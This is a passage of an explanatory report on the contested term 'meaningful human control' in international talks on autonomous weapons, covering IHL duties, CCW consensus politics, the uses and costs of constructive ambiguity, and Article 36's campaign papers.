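# Meaningful human control over weapons: the political uses of an undefined term

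## Autonomous weapons, the Geneva talks and the phrase at issue

Meaningful human control is the standard that people must keep a sufficient degree of control over weapons and attacks. It is used in the debate about autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, introduced the phrase in 2013. States have argued over it and close variants in Geneva and New York for more than a decade, but have never agreed on what degree of control is sufficient. Such wording is used both by governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons and by those that don't. States can therefore agree on the words and still disagree about what armed forces must do or whether a text should be legally binding.

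### What an autonomous weapon is

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a Geneva-based humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, described how autonomous weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). A person activates the weapon, and its sensors pick up signals such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signature. The system compares these with a "target profile" (a generalised description of a target, such as one type of military vehicle) and strikes if they match. The user does not choose the particular target and cannot know exactly when or where the weapon will hit it. This process does not require artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts landmines, which work on the same principle, as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. Its definition excludes missiles that steer themselves towards a target a person has already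 picked.

Autonomous weapons already in service include close-in weapon systems, which are automatic guns, mostly on warships, that fire at incoming missiles faster than any gunner could. An operator watches and can cancel or suspend the attack. According to the ICRC, most current use of autonomous weapons is similar. They attack missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians, and are almost always supervised by someone who can intervene.

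The Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, is harder to classify. It is a loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds a target and then flies into it. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya wrote in March 2021 that forces there had used such drones against retreating troops, and that their programming allowed attacks without a data link to an operator. The panel did not document a particular strike in which the drone chose its victims by itself. The October 2025 version of the ICRC's paper cites the panel's report in a passage on the spread of offensive autonomous weapons. However, Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of non-governmental organisations, says on its undated *Frequently asked questions* page that there are no verified reports yet of weapons that choose a target, and the time and place of attack, without human approval. That is hard to reconcile with the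 ICRC's definition, under which mines and close-in guns have long done so, and the count of autonomous weapons therefore depends on whose definition is used.

Military writers also sort weapons by the place of the human in the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot strike until a person approves the target, as when a drone crew releases each missile itself. With a human on the loop, the weapon strikes by itself while a person supervises and can stop it; the usual example is the close-in gun in its automatic mode. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene after activation, and the clearest example is a buried mine. A weapon counts as autonomous only if the human is on the loop or out of it. The labels describe only the human's position, so "on the loop" covers both an operator watching one slow system and an operator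 watching a swarm of fast ones.

### Three legal duties and the people who owe them

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already governs every attack, whatever the weapon. Three of its duties dominate the debate:

- Distinction: attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: do not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
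- Precautions: do everything feasible to verify the target, to keep civilian harm to a minimum, and to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

These duties bind people. Additional Protocol I of 1977, the treaty that sets out much of this law, places some of the precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC reasons that states and armed groups are abstract entities, so the law can work only through the decisions of human beings, who remain accountable for them. The judgements are also hard to reduce to measurements. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor like one about to shoulder a rifle, but the law protects only the first from attack. There is little dispute in Geneva that the duties do not fall on machines. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the chair's summary of the 2020 talks listed,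 as a possible basis for consensus, that the law imposes obligations on states, parties to conflict and individuals, "not machines".

The ICRC reasons that the user of an autonomous weapon makes the last legal judgement before switching it on, and so must be sure that every strike it might carry out will be lawful, across the whole area and period of operation. It argues that only strict limits on targets, area and duration make such a judgement possible. Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law writing for the Modern War Institute at the US military academy at West Point, accepts that attacks must comply with the law but argues that the law of armed conflict does not explicitly require human control. It requires that any weapon comply with existing obligations, and if an autonomous weapon passes legal review, she sees little to suggest a further duty. In her view, meaningful human control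 is a policy that states may choose, whereas the ICRC derives much of the concept's content from rules that already bind them.

### The Convention and its consensus rule

Most of the diplomacy has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980 to prohibit or restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Løvold explained in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) that the CCW is a framework convention whose specific rules are in five protocols, each on a category of weapon. One protocol restricts incendiary weapons, and another, from 1995, prohibits lasers designed to blind. A treaty on autonomous weapons within the CCW would be a sixth protocol.

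The Convention's 128 parties meet every year, and roughly every five years they hold a review conference, which takes the larger decisions about future work. In 2016 one of these conferences set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Despite its name, the group is open to all parties, and other states, international organisations and campaigners can attend. From 2024 to 2026 it met for thirty days in all under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, who kept revising a draft known as the rolling text.

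All these bodies work by consensus, so a text passes only if no party objects. The rule also applies to procedure. In November 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure for the annual meeting unless the parties restricted observers' participation, and the whole meeting had to be held informally, as Varella reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024). Even non-binding texts need consensus. When the last year of the expert group's mandate began, 128 states were still seeking it on a text that might prepare the way for negotiations, according to Le Poidevin (2026), in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. Campaigners call the rule a veto for military powers. In the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, 164 states backed a first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, according to Stop Killer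 Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*, but such a resolution does not oblige states to change their conduct.

Because the talks run by consensus, negotiators cannot outvote a reluctant state. They must find wording that it will accept, and it can ask for other wording in return. In 2023, for example, the parties instructed the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". A government that wanted a treaty could accept this as preparation for one, and a government that wanted a voluntary code could accept it too. Delegations fight over wording until the last day because whatever survives becomes the starting point for the next round. In September 2026, according to the United Nations' transcript of a preparatory meeting for the Seventh Review Conference, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced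 last-minute deletions and changes, some of them fundamental, to a text three years in the making. Austria still wanted the remaining text to serve as the basis for treaty negotiations.

### Who wants what

Stop Killer Robots was founded to demand an outright ban on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, and Pakistan asked for a ban as early as 2013. Calls for a ban alone have become less prominent, since the coalition now works for a treaty that combines prohibitions with regulation.

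The largest camp wants that combination, in a two-tier treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate all others. The ICRC would prohibit those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and those that target people. It would allow the rest to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, in places without civilians, with limits on time and area and with a human able to intervene. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for treaty talks in 2026. The number of states behind them depends on the question. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. In November the coalition announced that *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.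 Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the 98 as including states merely open to negotiating one, and neither count measures agreement on what the treaty should prohibit.

Other governments hold that existing law suffices. Russia told the September 2026 meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions. The United States also resists a treaty but, as Jurist reported from the November conference, favours voluntary norms. The options have hardly changed in eight years. According to Digital Watch, the expert group's 2018 report already listed a binding instrument, a political declaration, further discussion and no further legal measures.

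States that favor autonomous weapons can also endorse human control. In one statement, Russia rejected new restrictions, praised the "big advantages" of autonomous weapons, and described human control as an important element in ensuring compliance with the law, provided that each state decides on its form. In this report, "supporters" and "opponents" therefore refer only to positions on the weapons, not on the phrase "meaningful human control".

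### One phrase, one attack, three readings

Article 36's paper of 2013 urged the British government to "commit to, and elaborate, meaningful human control over individual attacks", as quoted in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025). There is still no agreed definition. The ICRC's *Expert Meeting on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the report of a meeting in March 2016, records that government experts broadly agreed that "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective" human control must remain, but that there was less clarity beyond that. For a 2024 report by the UN Secretary-General, states named several elements of such control, including enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, the ability to limit targets and switch the system off, and the ability to exercise judgement "to the extent required by" IHL. The Lieber Institute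 observes that the last of these leaves open whether it refers only to existing rules or also to new ones. The phrase remains in official use, and the ICRC put it in the title of a statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), during the November conference.

A scenario that Trabucco devised for the Modern War Institute illustrates what the missing definition means in practice. An armed drone over a near-future battlefield detects enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote location. It predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds and sends its operators a request to authorise a strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still deliberating. The drone fires with one second left, and six noncombatants die.

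A campaigner who follows Article 36's paper will find no meaningful human control here, because the paper called for a positive action by a human operator to initiate an attack, and nobody took one. A naval officer used to supervising a close-in gun may disagree, since the operator had the alert, knew the target and could have refused, but let the time run out. A military planner may also find control, but much earlier, when engineers set the bounds of the drone's behaviour and a commander decided to allow strikes in remote areas. The drone estimated that the vehicle was still in such an area.

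All three readings can be challenged. Trabucco objects that the campaigner's test gives up the speed for which armed forces want autonomy. She also doubts that supervision alone amounts to control, because people cannot keep pace with a fast machine, and because an operator may react differently to a display showing a 95 percent probability of an enemy than to one showing a 5 percent probability of a mistake. *Operationalising human control*, an article on Grounded Curiosity, an Australian site for military professionals, flatly rejects the planner's reading, saying that human input in earlier phases cannot substitute for control in use. A fuller record of the strike would not reconcile the three readings, because they differ over which human decision has to count.

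### Timeline, 2013 to November 2026

- 2013: Article 36 publishes the phrase. CCW parties agree to hold an informal meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons.
- 2014 to 2016: Experts meet informally three times.
- December 2016: The Fifth Review Conference creates the expert group.
- November 2017: The expert group holds its first session.
- November 2019: CCW parties endorse the group's guiding principles.
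- December 2021: The Sixth Review Conference agrees to continue discussions and stops short of treaty negotiations, as reported in Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate 'killer robots'* (2021).
- November 2023: 164 states back the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. CCW parties ask the expert group to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus.
- November 2024: The chair issues new versions of the rolling text.
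- September 2025: A group of 42 states delivers a joint statement at the expert group, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025).
- 4 September 2026: The expert group adopts its final report by consensus.
- October 2026: Seven states formally propose negotiations on a new protocol.
- 29 October 2026: 163 states vote for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, by the count in Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).
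- 16 to 21 November 2026: The Seventh Review Conference gives the expert group a mandate to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and leaves its legal form open.

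## How an undefined term can help negotiators, and what it costs

When negotiators cannot settle a point, they sometimes choose wording vague enough for each side to accept and read in its own way. Diplomats call this constructive ambiguity. According to the Center for Israel Education's *Constructive Ambiguity in Middle East Peacemaking*, it usually lets the parties reach an agreement while each keeps its original position. The Center adds that in Arab-Israeli diplomacy such wording "papered over" fundamental disagreements.

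Wording can also be unclear unintentionally. D'Amato (2010), in *Purposeful Ambiguity as International Legal Strategy*, points out that the word "state" plainly applies to Poland and Paraguay but less plainly to Gibraltar or the Vatican City. Other ambiguities in international law are deliberate, and his main example is the problem of the two Chinas. "Meaningful human control" is unclear in both ways, because any definition of "meaningful" would leave borderline cases and Article 36 left the word open on purpose. According to the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Article 36's memorandum for the first Geneva meeting, in May 2014, did not define the term and was meant to start a discussion about how much control people should keep.

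Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, describe imprecision in treaties as generally a deliberate choice made under political constraints, and seldom a drafting failure. Troitskiy, in *When is 'Enough' Enough?*, argues that ambiguity can help close a negotiation. His cases are the 1990 talks about NATO's future borders, the Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine and the Iran nuclear deal. But closing a negotiation is a modest test of success. Russian and Western officials still dispute what the West promised in 1990, and the Minsk agreements did not prevent Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

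### Five arguments for an open term

Academic supporters of "meaningful human control" say that people without technical knowledge can understand the term, that its constructive ambiguity can bridge governments' differing positions, and that it directs attention to what people must do. The case for leaving the term undefined is easier to test as five separate arguments.

The simplest benefit is that a government with no policy on autonomous weapons can endorse meaningful human control without first working out which of its own weapons would fail the test. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, credits the phrase with providing "a common language for discussion" that governments and publics can use whatever their technical knowledge. The early record supports this. Human Rights Watch (2014), which campaigned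 for a ban, reported that most states that spoke at the May 2014 meeting stressed the importance of meaningful human control over targeting and attack decisions. UNIDIR described the same meeting more cautiously, reporting that many states welcomed the concept as a useful basis for discussion while others thought it needed further study.

However, a binding treaty commits a state to more than a speech does, and vagueness may put some states off signing one. *Agree to Disagree?* (Kassab, 2020) models environmental agreements among countries whose institutions differ in capacity and who do not know one another's capacity. In the model, more precise wording can raise participation, depending on how capacity is distributed among the countries. The result may not carry over to weapons, but a state that cannot tell whether a treaty covers its missile-defence guns might prefer not to join.

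An open term also lets negotiators postpone the hardest question, how much control is enough. In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), the fullest defence of the term's vagueness, Crootof argues that states often find it easier to agree first on a progressive but vague principle and work out its content later. Her example is the right to life, which states accepted despite their different views on abortion and capital punishment. The protection of the ozone layer is a best-case example of this sequence. As Abbott and colleagues recount, states concluded a binding convention in 1985 with most of its commitments in general language, and two years later they added the precise rules of the Montreal Protocol.

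Article 36 (2014) expected something similar. In its paper for the May 2014 meeting, it predicted "divergent views about the nature and extent of that control" and said a key question for states was the threshold below which control stops being meaningful. Roff and Moyes (2021), the second of whom works for Article 36, present the phrase as a positive starting point on which many states and campaigners broadly agree, if not in detail. They list what negotiators would still have to settle, including what people must control and how far engineers can program "human control" into a machine in advance. Postponement only helps if the parties come back to such questions. The ozone negotiators did so within two years, whereas the states in Geneva have had more than ten.

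The third argument is that negotiators can debate human duties instead of what "autonomy" is. The debate over definitions had gone badly. British military doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding higher-level intent, which no existing weapon could do, so on that definition the Geneva talks concerned a distant future. The American definition was close to the ICRC's and brought into the talks weapons already in service, including defensive guns that hardly anyone wanted to prohibit. Negotiators who start from human control can ask what the user must know, what the user must decide and who can stop the attack, whether the weapon is a close-in gun, a loitering munition or a future swarm. UNIDIR saw this as a way to shift attention from speculation about future technology to the expectation that weapons will conform to established norms.

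The change of subject does not end the dispute over definitions. Crootof shows this with an attempt by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, to define meaningful human control. CNAS required that operators make informed decisions, have sufficient information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and receive proper training on a weapon designed and tested for effective control. States would then argue about "informed", "sufficient" and "proper". Crootof still considers this progress, because those arguments concern things that armed forces can change. Some campaigners, however, have defined autonomous weapons as weapons that operate without meaningful human control. That definition merges the two disputes again, because nobody can say which weapons are autonomous without first deciding what control is meaningful.

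Supporters also argue that open wording leaves room for changing technology. Crootof compares the phrase with two old rules that prohibit weapons that are by nature indiscriminate and weapons that cause "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". Both rules clearly ban some extreme weapons, leave wide room for good-faith disagreement about less extreme ones, and apply to weapons invented after the rules were drafted. UNIDIR drew the same comparison and concluded that a precise definition of meaningful human control was perhaps unnecessary.

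An experiment by the political scientist Canfil (2026), in *Convergent Flexibility*, helps to test this claim. Canfil recruited 450 law students and lawyers through a writing contest and asked them to advise a client on whether an imaginary treaty limiting certain satellites restricted a new one. Canfil randomly varied whether the treaty's wording was specific or general, whether the satellite's orbit was familiar or novel, and whether the client was a neutral registry or a government that wanted to launch. When the orbit was novel, participants given specific wording tended to conclude that the treaty did not restrict the satellite. Those given general wording tended to conclude that it did, even when their client wanted the opposite answer.

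Canfil attributes the result to generality, which he distinguishes from vagueness. A general word like "vehicle" covers carts, cars and whatever people invent next. A vague word has no clear boundary, so opposite readings are equally plausible and interpreters disagree more as new cases arise. In "meaningful human control over weapons", "weapons" is general and covers a drone swarm without amendment, while "meaningful" is vague. If Canfil's distinction holds outside an experiment with an imaginary treaty, the phrase will probably cover new weapons as they are developed, but states will probably keep disagreeing about whether human control over a given weapon is meaningful.

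The last argument is that once most states have affirmed an expectation of human control, the burden of proof falls on any government that wants a weapon without it. Boillot (2014), in *Remarks on autonomous weapons systems at CCW, 13 Nov 2014*, told delegates that people already expect human control over when, where and how armed forces use weapons, and that existing law implies such control but does not explicitly require it. A government that wants a weapon without meaningful human control would then have to explain why, and few would want to. Kakko (2022), in *Meaningful Human Control as an Exceptional Concept*, notes that no country has publicly called for weapons completely out of human control. Crootof reports that some lawyers go further and infer from the lack of opposition that the principle already binds all states as customary law, the unwritten law that arises from what states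 do and accept as obligatory.

Yet a government can avoid the burden by objecting to the word "meaningful" and not to human control itself. According to Kakko, Russia held that "meaningful human control" merely politicises the discussion. Crootof quotes the chair's report on the 2015 meeting, which records that several states found the concept "too vague, subjective and unclear". The vagueness that makes the phrase easy to endorse also gives reluctant states a respectable reason to refuse it. A customary rule is also difficult to infer from this record, because states that endorse different standards in the same words have not shown that they accept one obligation.

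### A worked example

Suppose that experts could score the human control over any attack from 0, if nobody has any influence over it, to 10, if a well-informed person decides every detail. Suppose also that state A reads "meaningful human control" as a score of at least 8, state B as at least 5 and state C as at least 2. These readings resemble three that Crootof describes, in which a human is in the loop, on the loop, or out of it with the original programming as the only control.

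Assume also that each state will sign a precise rule only if the rule uses that state's own figure. A stricter rule would make it give up weapons it wants to keep, and signing a weaker one would suggest that it accepts attacks it considers wrong.

| Text on offer | State A (at least 8) | State B (at least 5) | State C (at least 2) | Attacks that all signatories agree to exclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
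| "Control of at least 8" | Signs | Refuses: too strict | Refuses: too strict | Below 8, but A is alone |
| "Control of at least 5" | Refuses: too weak | Signs | Refuses: too strict | Below 5, but B is alone |
| "Control of at least 2" | Refuses: too weak | Refuses: too weak | Signs | Below 2, but C is alone |
| "Meaningful human control" | Signs | Signs | Signs | Below 2, for all three |

All three governments will sign the undefined text, but no precise rule gets more than one signature. Each government can present the text at home as the rule it wanted, and none has to give up a weapon or approve an attack it condemns.

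If an attack scores 1, all three states call it a breach. If it scores 3, only A and B do, and if it scores 6, only A does. The three have therefore jointly excluded only attacks that score below 2, which C, the most permissive, had already ruled out for itself. A and B will hold their own forces to higher standards, but they would have done that without an agreement.

This outcome assumes that A and B refuse weak rules. If they were willing to accept one as a first step, all three states could sign "control of at least 2", which would exclude exactly the same attacks as the undefined phrase. The two texts would still differ in what the states could do next. Only the undefined phrase would let A accuse C of a breach over an attack that scores 3, and C would then have to defend its reading in public. But the undefined phrase would also let C quietly lower its reading from 2 to 1, and all three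 states would then jointly exclude fewer attacks. If pressure from A and B instead moved C from 2 to 4, they would jointly exclude more attacks without having to renegotiate the text.

Real governments have no such scale. Crootof notes that people may control a weapon's targets, how much force it uses, and when and where it attacks, and that a commander who sets the rules of engagement exercises a different kind of control from the person who carries out the order. A state can be strict about one of these and lax about another, so governments that endorse the phrase may not know how much they disagree.

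### Words, content and legal form

The example suggests a yardstick for the cases that follow. States can agree on three levels:

- Agreement on words: they accept the same phrase.
- Agreement on content: they accept that the phrase requires the same conduct, and so would sort the same attacks into permitted and prohibited.
- Agreement on legal form: they accept the same status for the text, binding or non-binding.

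A, B and C agree fully on the wording, but they agree on the content only below 2. The example doesn't specify a legal form, since all three could have signed a treaty, a political declaration or a conference report.

The yardstick draws on Abbott and colleagues, who use three dimensions to describe how far states have turned an international commitment into law. Obligation is whether the commitment legally binds states, precision is how clearly it defines the required conduct, and delegation is whether states have given a third party authority to interpret and apply it. Each can vary without the others. An explicitly non-binding declaration can have the same substance as a treaty. A binding treaty can also be very vague. For example, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges its parties "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament, but sets no date and requires no particular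 result. Agreement on legal form is therefore no evidence of agreement on content, or vice versa.

Delegation affects whether agreement on words can later become agreement on content. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibited conspiracies "in restraint of trade" without listing them, and American courts built up precedent that defines what companies may not do. The founders of the European Economic Community likewise combined specific bans, such as one on price-fixing, with a general standard that the European Court applied to unforeseen cases. Most of international politics has no comparable institution. Abbott and colleagues observe that states mostly interpret for themselves the vague norms that govern their conduct, and that no legislature can overturn a self-serving reading. The CCW has no court that could decide which of A, B and C is right.

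### What the openness costs

Critics object that the weakest reading will prevail, because State C can sign, change nothing and claim to honour the agreement. Abbott and colleagues support the objection in part, agreeing that general wording encourages self-interested interpretation and that some provisions are so general that nobody can meaningfully assess compliance. But they also note that drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour may slow down more for a sign reading "drive slowly" than for a speed limit of 55. A vague standard can therefore restrain those who take it seriously more than a precise but lenient one. The states have jointly ruled out only what the weakest reading excludes, but some may restrain themselves further, and military practice may change the standard over time.

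A postponed disagreement also tends to come back. Campaigners against anti-personnel landmines argued that the existing rule against indiscriminate weapons already prohibited them. The United States replied, as Crootof recounts, that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves after a time, were not inherently unlawful. The existing rule did not settle the dispute, and the states that wanted a ban wrote a separate treaty in 1997, which the United States did not join. With autonomous weapons, the disagreement might return at a worse time, after a strike like the one in Trabucco's scenario. Governments that had all endorsed meaningful human control might only then discover how differently they read it, when one of them would have a reason to defend the most convenient reading.

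The third drawback is delay. In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, published in the magazine *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Arthur Holland Michel (2026) calls the word "meaningful" the Achilles' heel of a debate that has gone in widening circles for a dozen years. Interpretations of the word still range from a hand directly on the trigger to an engineer's code, and he argues that it has lost meaning as states have fought over it.

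Kakko reproduces a table from the expert group's 2018 report that lets readers assemble the terms used in that year's talks. It lists four verbs (such as "maintaining" and "preserving"), six qualifiers (including "meaningful", "appropriate" and "minimum indispensable extent of") and eight nouns (such as "control", "judgment" and "supervision"), which combine into 192 possible phrases. Kakko considers most of the rival terms essentially the same in meaning, since all refer to the role of the human, and points out that Article 36 itself once offered "sufficient" and "appropriate" as alternatives to "meaningful". If Kakko is right, delegations spent years choosing among terms that meant nearly the same thing.

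They may have had better reasons than that suggests. In a forum that works by consensus, a delegation can oppose a treaty by disputing its key term, and it would find another term to dispute if that one were dropped. Holland Michel himself lists "multilateral dysfunction" among the causes of the stalemate. The chair of the expert group later replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but states still disagreed about whether to have a treaty. The word "meaningful" probably prolonged the talks, but there is little reason to think that a better adjective would have produced a treaty.

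Holland Michel's proposed replacement has a similar weakness. He suggests "mindful" human control, under which the user of a weapon is present, conscious and undistracted. He calls this standard more precise and measurable, and investigators could examine after a strike whether the user was paying attention and questioned the machine's output. But states could argue about how mindful a user must be, just as they have argued about "meaningful". An attentive operator may also lack the time or information to prevent a mistake. Holland Michel concedes that it may be too late to change the term, but suggests that mindfulness could at least help in judging whether control is meaningful.

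### Crootof's floor and the missing interpreter

Vague new wording might also weaken existing law. Kgomosotho (2025), in *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*, warns that new terms in international governance are never neutral, since they can shift obligations and change the standards by which others judge a state's conduct. But he regards the long scrutiny of "meaningful human control" as a model for how states should treat such terms, and so sees some of the time that Holland Michel considers wasted as due diligence. The chair's 2015 report says that the concept may be useful as policy, but also warns that using it as a legal criterion could undermine the law on targeting by introducing ambiguity.

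Crootof replies with what she calls an interpretive floor, made up of the existing duties of distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions. States may interpret "meaningful human control" in many ways, including ones that add requirements to those duties, but no interpretation may conflict with them or lower the protection they give. For instance, a commander could not excuse disproportionate harm to civilians by citing their close personal control over the attack.

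Crootof is mainly concerned about readings that demand too much human control, although the word "floor" may suggest a minimum. Her example is the set of conditions that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts critical of autonomous weapons, proposed in 2014. A commander or operator would have to have full awareness of the target area, take an active mental part in the attack with enough time to deliberate, and be able to stop the attack quickly. CNAS objected that people have fought without perfect awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock.

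Crootof adds a humanitarian objection. Suppose a commander can attack a target with either a precision-guided munition or a piloted bomber. The pilot is closer to the attack and may see more of it. The munition may still be the better choice for both sides, because it keeps the attacker's troops at a distance and its accuracy reduces the force needed and the likely harm to civilians. Crootof would reject outright any definition of "meaningful human control" that required the commander to send the bomber, because people might die for the sake of more control.

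Her floor therefore addresses the worry that the phrase could erode humanitarian law, but it does little about the weakest reading. In the worked example, State C can accept the floor in full and keep its reading at 2, because the floor does not correspond to any number on the scale. An attack that scores 9 falls below the floor if the attacker ignored an obvious risk to civilians, while an attack that scores 3 may satisfy it, for example when a ship's automatic gun destroys a missile over empty sea.

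Even without an agreed interpreter, the floor is secure against an open claim that human control excuses a breach of humanitarian law. Humanitarian law binds states whether or not they endorse any phrase about control, and the drafters of a treaty could add a clause saying that nothing in it reduces existing obligations. The floor is much less secure when states disagree about how it applies to a particular attack. Suppose A accuses C of a breach because no person verified the target. C answers that its sensors identify such targets more reliably than people do, and that waiting for a person would have led to deaths. Both appeal to the duty to take feasible precautions, but "feasible" is undefined, as is "excessive" in the rule on proportionality.

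Existing institutions would seldom settle such a case. States review the legality of their own new weapons, so C would judge its own weapon. Crootof expects these reviews to give "meaningful human control" a more concrete meaning through state practice, but they could just as well produce different meanings in different countries. International criminal courts can interpret the duties when they try individuals, but Crootof points out that international criminal law holds people liable only for wilful action. If a well-tested weapon did something that nobody had intended or foreseen, there might be no one to convict, and the court might never have to decide how much control the law required.

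## How campaigners used the phrase to argue for prohibition and regulation

Article 36 coined "meaningful human control" while arguing with the British government. On 23 April 2013 it hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition later renamed Stop Killer Robots. Its press release that day, *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013), announced a paper on contradictions in British policy. Ministers had already promised to keep weapons under human control, and Article 36 wanted them to explain what the promise covered.

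### The 2013 paper on British policy

Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) contrasts two official statements. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Two years earlier, the Ministry of Defence had published a doctrine note about a drone that searches an area for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, who can authorise an attack. The ministry wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" to let the drone fire on the basis of its own sensors, and considered this "entirely legal" if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of humanitarian law and satisfied the rules of engagement.

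Article 36 objected that the minister's promise did not clearly exclude the ministry's drone. Somebody always sets a few parameters of a mission, even for a weapon that finds and attacks targets by itself, so every weapon is under human control in a minimal sense. The organisation asked the government to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks and to spell out what that involved. It also wanted a firmer commitment not to develop fully autonomous weapons, and support for a treaty to prohibit them. Besides the positive action by an operator, its minimum conditions included that the people responsible know about the target area, the reason for suggesting an object as a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's effects, and that they answer for the outcome.

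The government held that existing law sufficed. Article 36 conceded that the law did not explicitly prohibit such weapons or require meaningful human control, and used this to put ministers in a dilemma. If they thought the weapons were already unlawful, they should say so and support a treaty that made it explicit. If they thought the weapons were lawful, they had all the more reason to write the requirement into law, since nothing else would hold them to their promise. The argument works well against a government that has truly renounced the weapons, but has no force against one that wants to keep the option.

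Alistair Burt, a Foreign Office minister, said in March that the British government had no plans to call for a ban on autonomous weapons but remained "firmly committed" to effective control. After a parliamentary debate in June, he wrote a letter supporting international discussions but stressing that Britain did not intend to rule out developing such weapons, according to Article 36's *Letter from UK Government reiterates position on killer robots*. The government and its critics both spoke of human control, but they did not agree on what it required or on a treaty.

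In an article for the Lieber Institute, Masoud Zamani, who teaches international law at the University of British Columbia, finds the 2013 paper confusing because it first uses "meaningful human control" for something the government should commit to in attacks, and then for a test of which weapons the government must not develop. This double use helps explain how the phrase was later used, since a duty to control attacks leads naturally to rules on how armed forces use their weapons, while a test for weapons leads to a list of prohibited ones.

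### Why "meaningful"

Article 36 (2016) explained its choice of the word "meaningful" in a background paper for the Geneva meeting of April 2016. The paper starts from the premises that most people consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer suggests it, without understanding the situation, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. Some control is therefore necessary, and it has to be substantial. The word "meaningful" expresses this requirement without specifying how much control is enough.

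Article 36 had considered other words. It thought that "appropriate" depended too much on context, and that "effective" and "sufficient" pointed to outcomes rather than a principle. It also liked that "meaningful" suggested human meaning, as opposed to something "administrative, technical or bureaucratic". These distinctions can matter in practice, because an automatic gun that reliably hits incoming missiles is in one sense under effective control even if the person at the console has no idea what it is doing. But Article 36 did not insist on "meaningful". It admitted that the alternatives would also be vague until states had worked out what control must consist of, and it suspected that some objections to "meaningful" came from diplomats who disliked a formula that states had not devised.

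States were meant to define the term. In 2013, Article 36 wrote that a "robust definition" of meaningful human control should be the central focus of efforts to prohibit fully autonomous weapons.

### Four elements and one attack

A second briefing paper for the April 2016 meeting, Roff and Moyes's *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, went further towards such a definition. It names four elements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human action with a potential for timely intervention; and accountability to a certain standard. Armed forces would have to ensure all four before, during and after using a weapon.

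A weapon already in service shows how an investigator might check them. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) describes the SMArt 155, a "sensor-fused" munition. A commander chooses the area it will search. Its sensors look for a set of characteristics, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and the munition strikes the first object that matches. The commander cannot redirect it after launch. Suppose an artillery commander fires one at a crossroads where a reconnaissance drone has spotted enemy armoured vehicles, and it destroys a school bus.

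The investigator would start with the test records, which date from long before the attack. A predictable munition responds as expected in known conditions. A reliable one seldom fails, and fails safely when it does, for instance by neutralising itself if it finds no target. A munition is transparent if the soldiers who use it, and not only its engineers, can understand how it works. Here the investigator would most need to know what else has an engine that looks like an armoured vehicle's. Article 36 warned that a tractor, a lorry or a school bus might match. In its memorandum of May 2014, it complained that neither manufacturers nor armed forces had published which civilian objects fitted the target profiles of such weapons, or how they had tested this. If nobody had tested the munition on buses, the commander could not have predicted what it would do at a crossroads with civilian traffic.

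For the second element, Roff and Moyes require the user to understand the intended outcome, the technology and the place. To check this, the investigator would need the fire order, the commander's training record and the latest images of the site. A commander might know what the munition was for and how it worked, but not that a school bus used the road every afternoon.

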